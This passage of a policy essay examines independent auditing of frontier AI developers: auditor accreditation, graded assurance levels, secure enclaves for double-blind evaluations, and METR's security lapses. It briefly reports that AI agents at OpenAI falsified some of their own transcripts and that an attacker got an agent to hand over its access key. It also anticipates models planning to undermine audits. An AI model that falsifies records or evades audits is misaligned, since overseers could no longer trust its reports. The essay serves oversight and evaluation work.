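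The alternatives also have problems. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, and Trump said of the accord's signatories, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Developers have the skills, but a competitor would gain from finding fault and from seeing trade secrets, and companies that review one another might agree to be lenient. One former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a celebrated programmer, but he could not examine six companies alone.

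Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. Eric Syphard, its head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes code with security flaws. Booz Allen would have less reason to share a safety group's outlook, but it also has clients to please. Desai argues that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system. A new joint service from AIUC and AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, is meant to combine both groups' skills by pairing a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

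Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to face independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. That would address competence and some conflicts of interest, but the developer could still pick the friendliest accredited firm. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit evaluators and fund them. It says that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes also test models, though they too have mostly needed the developer's agreement. Funding from a clearinghouse would resemble the central pool that paid Gujarat's auditors. To match the rest of Gujarat's reform, the clearinghouse would also have to assign the auditors and check their work.

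Whoever runs an accreditation body could exclude evaluators for their opinions. An administration hostile to effective altruism might refuse to accredit METR, and a body close to the safety groups might reject a contractor that took those groups' fears less seriously. Published criteria covering skill, income, past employers and family ties would make this harder than a general judgment about whom to trust, and a rejected evaluator could cite them in an appeal.

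## Proposed assurance levels and secure ways to give access

Accreditation could show that an auditor is competent, but not how thorough a particular audit was. An auditor might call a company's risk low after three weeks of queries or after two years with access to its internal logs. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to distinguish such audits. Brundage, the lead author, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit.

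### Auditing the whole company

The proposal asks auditors to assess a company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier internal model.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the results no longer apply.
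- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but helps with them as part of an agent that can use tools.
- The public product is secure, but a thief could reach the model's weights through a poorly protected research system.

The Hugging Face attack fits the first of these, because an audit of ChatGPT would not have covered the unreleased model that most of the agents ran on.

Auditors would study a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. They might review management once or twice a year, look again after a release or an incident, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. A finding would expire once the conditions it was based on had changed.

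### The four levels

| Level | Length | Main access | Could detect | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, its reasoning, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
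| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal safety messages, power to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and buildings at short notice | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

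Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer now and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

The main difference between the levels is how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one the public uses, but still assumes that the company is not lying. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control. Its findings should be reliable even if a rich and determined company is trying to cheat, so it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement.

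A high assurance level would not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are terrible. Companies might still advertise "AAL-3" as if it were a safety award.

A high assurance level also would not guarantee that the public learns much, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report showed. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair, and sending disputes over redactions to arbitration. METR's placement at Anthropic provides some of the continuing access that AAL-3 calls for, but METR has no oversight body to report to. Even AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors, and nobody yet accredits auditors of frontier developers.

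### Stating what the auditor could see

An assurance level combines several things that a company can grant separately. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three of them: access to the model, information about it, and time. They wanted to make sense of the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, and they propose three access levels:

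- AL1 gives evaluators queries to the model before release, including a version with few safeguards, and basic information about it. It would suit a minor update.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and details of how the company ran its own tests. It would suit a model with much greater abilities than the last.
- AL3 adds activations, gradients, full internal test reports and a detailed account of the training data. It would suit a case where the decision to release depends on the results.

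The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows longer. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, less than even the lowest level allows. Deeper access can partly make up for less time. For example, an evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer samples. But extensive training records are of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read them.

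Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". They think it is unlikely to create serious security risks. They also think existing technical and legal safeguards, such as confidentiality agreements, could probably deal with any that remain. They found no case of outside evaluators testing white-box access on a closed model.

The two scales are easy to confuse. AAL-1 includes the model's scores for each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL2. A reader would learn more from a plain list of what the auditor saw, and *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a format for one. An audit card records who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Auditors must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

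Staufer and colleagues checked 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some of them by developers, against this template. Only seven specified the evaluators' access and resources. Three covered the evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly for people hired to provide a human comparison. None stated what change would make its findings out of date.

An audit card would cost little and require no new technology. METR and Redwood Research's account of their terms at OpenAI already contains most of what a card requires. But Staufer and colleagues scored disclosure, not quality, so an auditor who admits that nobody reviewed the work and explains why gets full marks for that item. Readers also cannot check whether a card is accurate.

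### The theft of METR's access key

Companies have reason to fear that a thief could reach their secrets through an auditor. In an August post, METR (2026) described two of its own security failures. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login page and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its access key.

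The attacker then used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 of credits, as much as Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for an AAL-1 audit. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily. The developer had also supplied the credits for free, so METR had no bill to alert it and the key had no spending limit.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a route into a database that contained some sensitive model outputs. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid the researcher a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw.

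The stolen key worked only on models that anyone could buy. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards could have done far more damage. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and set up alerts for unusual use. Developers have security failures too, and Brundage and colleagues count at least two that have had research secrets stolen. Still, every auditor with a copy of a secret gives thieves another target, and a small non-profit will struggle to match a large company's defences.

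### Ways to limit what an auditor can leak

Several of the usual protections come from banking, mergers and other fields where outsiders handle secrets:

- Auditors can work on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood's team did at OpenAI. The files stay in the building, but the company can more easily see what the auditors are looking at.
- The company can issue monitored laptops, which make copying harder and leaks easier to trace. Staff may be less willing to confide in an auditor whose messages their employer can read.
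- A clean room is an isolated office or computer system where reviewers study confidential material and take out only agreed results. Companies planning a merger also use "clean teams", whose members see the secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. This would help with the fear that an auditor will carry one developer's methods to another.
- Access by role gives each auditor only what the task requires, through an account that expires. METR already did some of this. The researcher whose server was attacked had no access to sensitive models, which limited the harm. The drawback is that nobody may see enough to connect two warning signs.
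- A restricted interface lets auditors work with activations or gradients while the weights stay on the developer's computers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes one that also controls how much data leaves, since an auditor could use enough internal signals to reconstruct part of a model's design.

These methods mainly protect the company, but auditors also have information to protect, especially their test questions, which could end up in the next model's training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for secure audits ignore this and let the model's owner see the whole test.

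### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can keep both sides' secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how to use one for an evaluation:

1. One side rents a machine with special chips that encrypt everything in memory, so that the cloud company running the machine cannot read it.
2. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software on the machine. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on, which should have no way to send out anything except the results.
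3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data anywhere.
5. The machine runs the test, releases the results to whoever was meant to receive them and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues argue that the chip maker and the cloud company would have to collude to break this protection. But ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing a useful extra defence that is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack (*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, 2025).

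Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could show mathematically that a particular model passed a particular test without revealing the weights. It would first publish a digital fingerprint of the model so that it could not swap in another later. But someone has to specify the test in advance, so auditors could not follow up on unexpected results, and the calculations are still too slow for frontier models. The proposals discussed in *Ensuring mutual privacy* also let the company see the whole audit.

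### What the enclave pilots achieved

Early trials used no secret models or data. In 2024 OpenMined, which develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute on a test that used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were loaded.

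In August 2026 Google announced the first such test with a secret model and secret questions. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The pilot shows that the method can work, but the paper does not report how the model scored, so it is unclear whether the tests found anything.

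Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing an article by the chip maker Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing.

Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that Google cannot see the test prompts, but the technical paper gives reasons to be less certain. Google could not run the model without some of its own secret code, so nobody outside could inspect everything, and AVERI accepted this. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the fingerprint. The design is meant to protect an evaluator from a dishonest cloud company, but here the cloud company was also the company being tested. The design is still a good defence against test prompts leaking into training data by accident.

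The Google pilot protected secrets but did not give auditors deeper access, since AVERI saw only the model's answers. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain tried to look inside a model in an enclave, using GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave, report that it slowed this kind of work by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use.

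The inspection tool added more time than the enclave did. In one comparison, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave, nearly five times as long. Better software could reduce the delay somewhat. An auditor could probably tolerate the delay, but no developer has yet offered a secret model for such a test.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests also publishing the enclave's signed results in a public register, so that customers could check that the model they are using is the one that passed. Running benchmarks on a prototype cost 2.2 times as much as running them on an ordinary processor.

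### Whether auditors could deliver the higher levels

If assurance levels rise with access, an auditor with full access to the weights might earn a higher level without finding more faults, because auditors may not yet be able to use that access well. In the auditing experiments described earlier, tools for reading a model's internals often added little and sometimes misled the investigator.

This objection to AAL-3 is weaker than it looks, because much of the added confidence would come from logs, messages, interviews and the freedom to follow a lead. METR and Redwood learned far more at OpenAI once they had most of the transcripts, even without interacting with the main model. But the label should depend on auditors' ability to find problems as well as their access. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would at least show whether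 two teams agree.

The hardest problem at the higher levels is proving that the company hasn't left anything out. An enclave can show that a test ran properly on one model, but it can't rule out that the company has others. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for computing power. If auditors know how many chips a company has and what they were used for, the computing power left unexplained limits how large a secret training run could be. Rewards for whistleblowers could help uncover what this accounting misses. Neither method would reliably catch an employee who carries model weights out of the building on a USB stick.

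Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible in January, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. That timeline looks optimistic. Google's pilot used a small model on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many machines working together. Even in the pilot, the evaluators could not inspect all the code. AAL-4 would also require destroying sample chips to check for tampering, and giving several audit teams access to everything.

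The models themselves may also make auditing harder. The January paper predicted that it would be at least a few months before AI systems could plan sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. By July, agents at OpenAI were falsifying some of their own transcripts, though apparently as small experiments and not to fool auditors.

### Who would check the auditors

Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 for accrediting AI auditors and creating a board to oversee them. Brundage and colleagues develop both ideas. Auditors would earn a basic qualification and could add specialties such as biosecurity, and academics could train to do part-time audit work. They model the board on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the work of financial auditors. An AI version would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from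 bad auditors. Several governments could appoint its members, so that no single administration controlled it.

The paper also calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. The White House accord leaves six of those companies to hire their own auditors by the same date. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in the outcome.

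*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment scheme could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". CDT cites New York's hiring law as too narrow to change much.

The AVERI proposal does well on the first point because auditors would look beyond a single model. It is less convincing on the second because its four kinds of risk include addiction and self-harm but do not single out discrimination, the harm that New York's audits were meant to reveal. On the third, Brundage and colleagues warn lawmakers against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits. They would protect auditors who act in good faith, since a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the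 riskiest systems for fear of being sued. But someone would still have to be liable for harm.

### Who would make companies accept a higher level

A frontier developer would need a strong reason to give up control over what auditors see and whom they tell. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because even AAL-3 would cost the developer only a few million dollars a year.

Insurers could give developers an incentive to get good audits. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. A business that has to bear such losses would have a reason to buy from a developer with a good audit, and an insurer could offer it a lower premium for doing so. But Brundage and colleagues expect this to work mainly for everyday failures, such as a customer-service agent that gives away refunds. Insurers have no record of past losses from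 which to price a catastrophe.

Investors and business customers can ask for audits too, though they have little influence over a company that sells almost nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence. Governments could refuse to buy AI for hospitals or the military unless it has been audited at a stated assurance level. This requirement could come sooner than a general law, but it would not bind developers that do no business with the government.

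Pressure from customers and insurers might be enough to make AAL-1, and perhaps AAL-2, normal, since a developer can agree to either and still choose its auditor. Under AAL-3, the developer can no longer pay the auditor or keep the full report from outsiders. Few companies are likely to give up both powers unless a law makes them, and the Illinois law doesn't require them to give up either.
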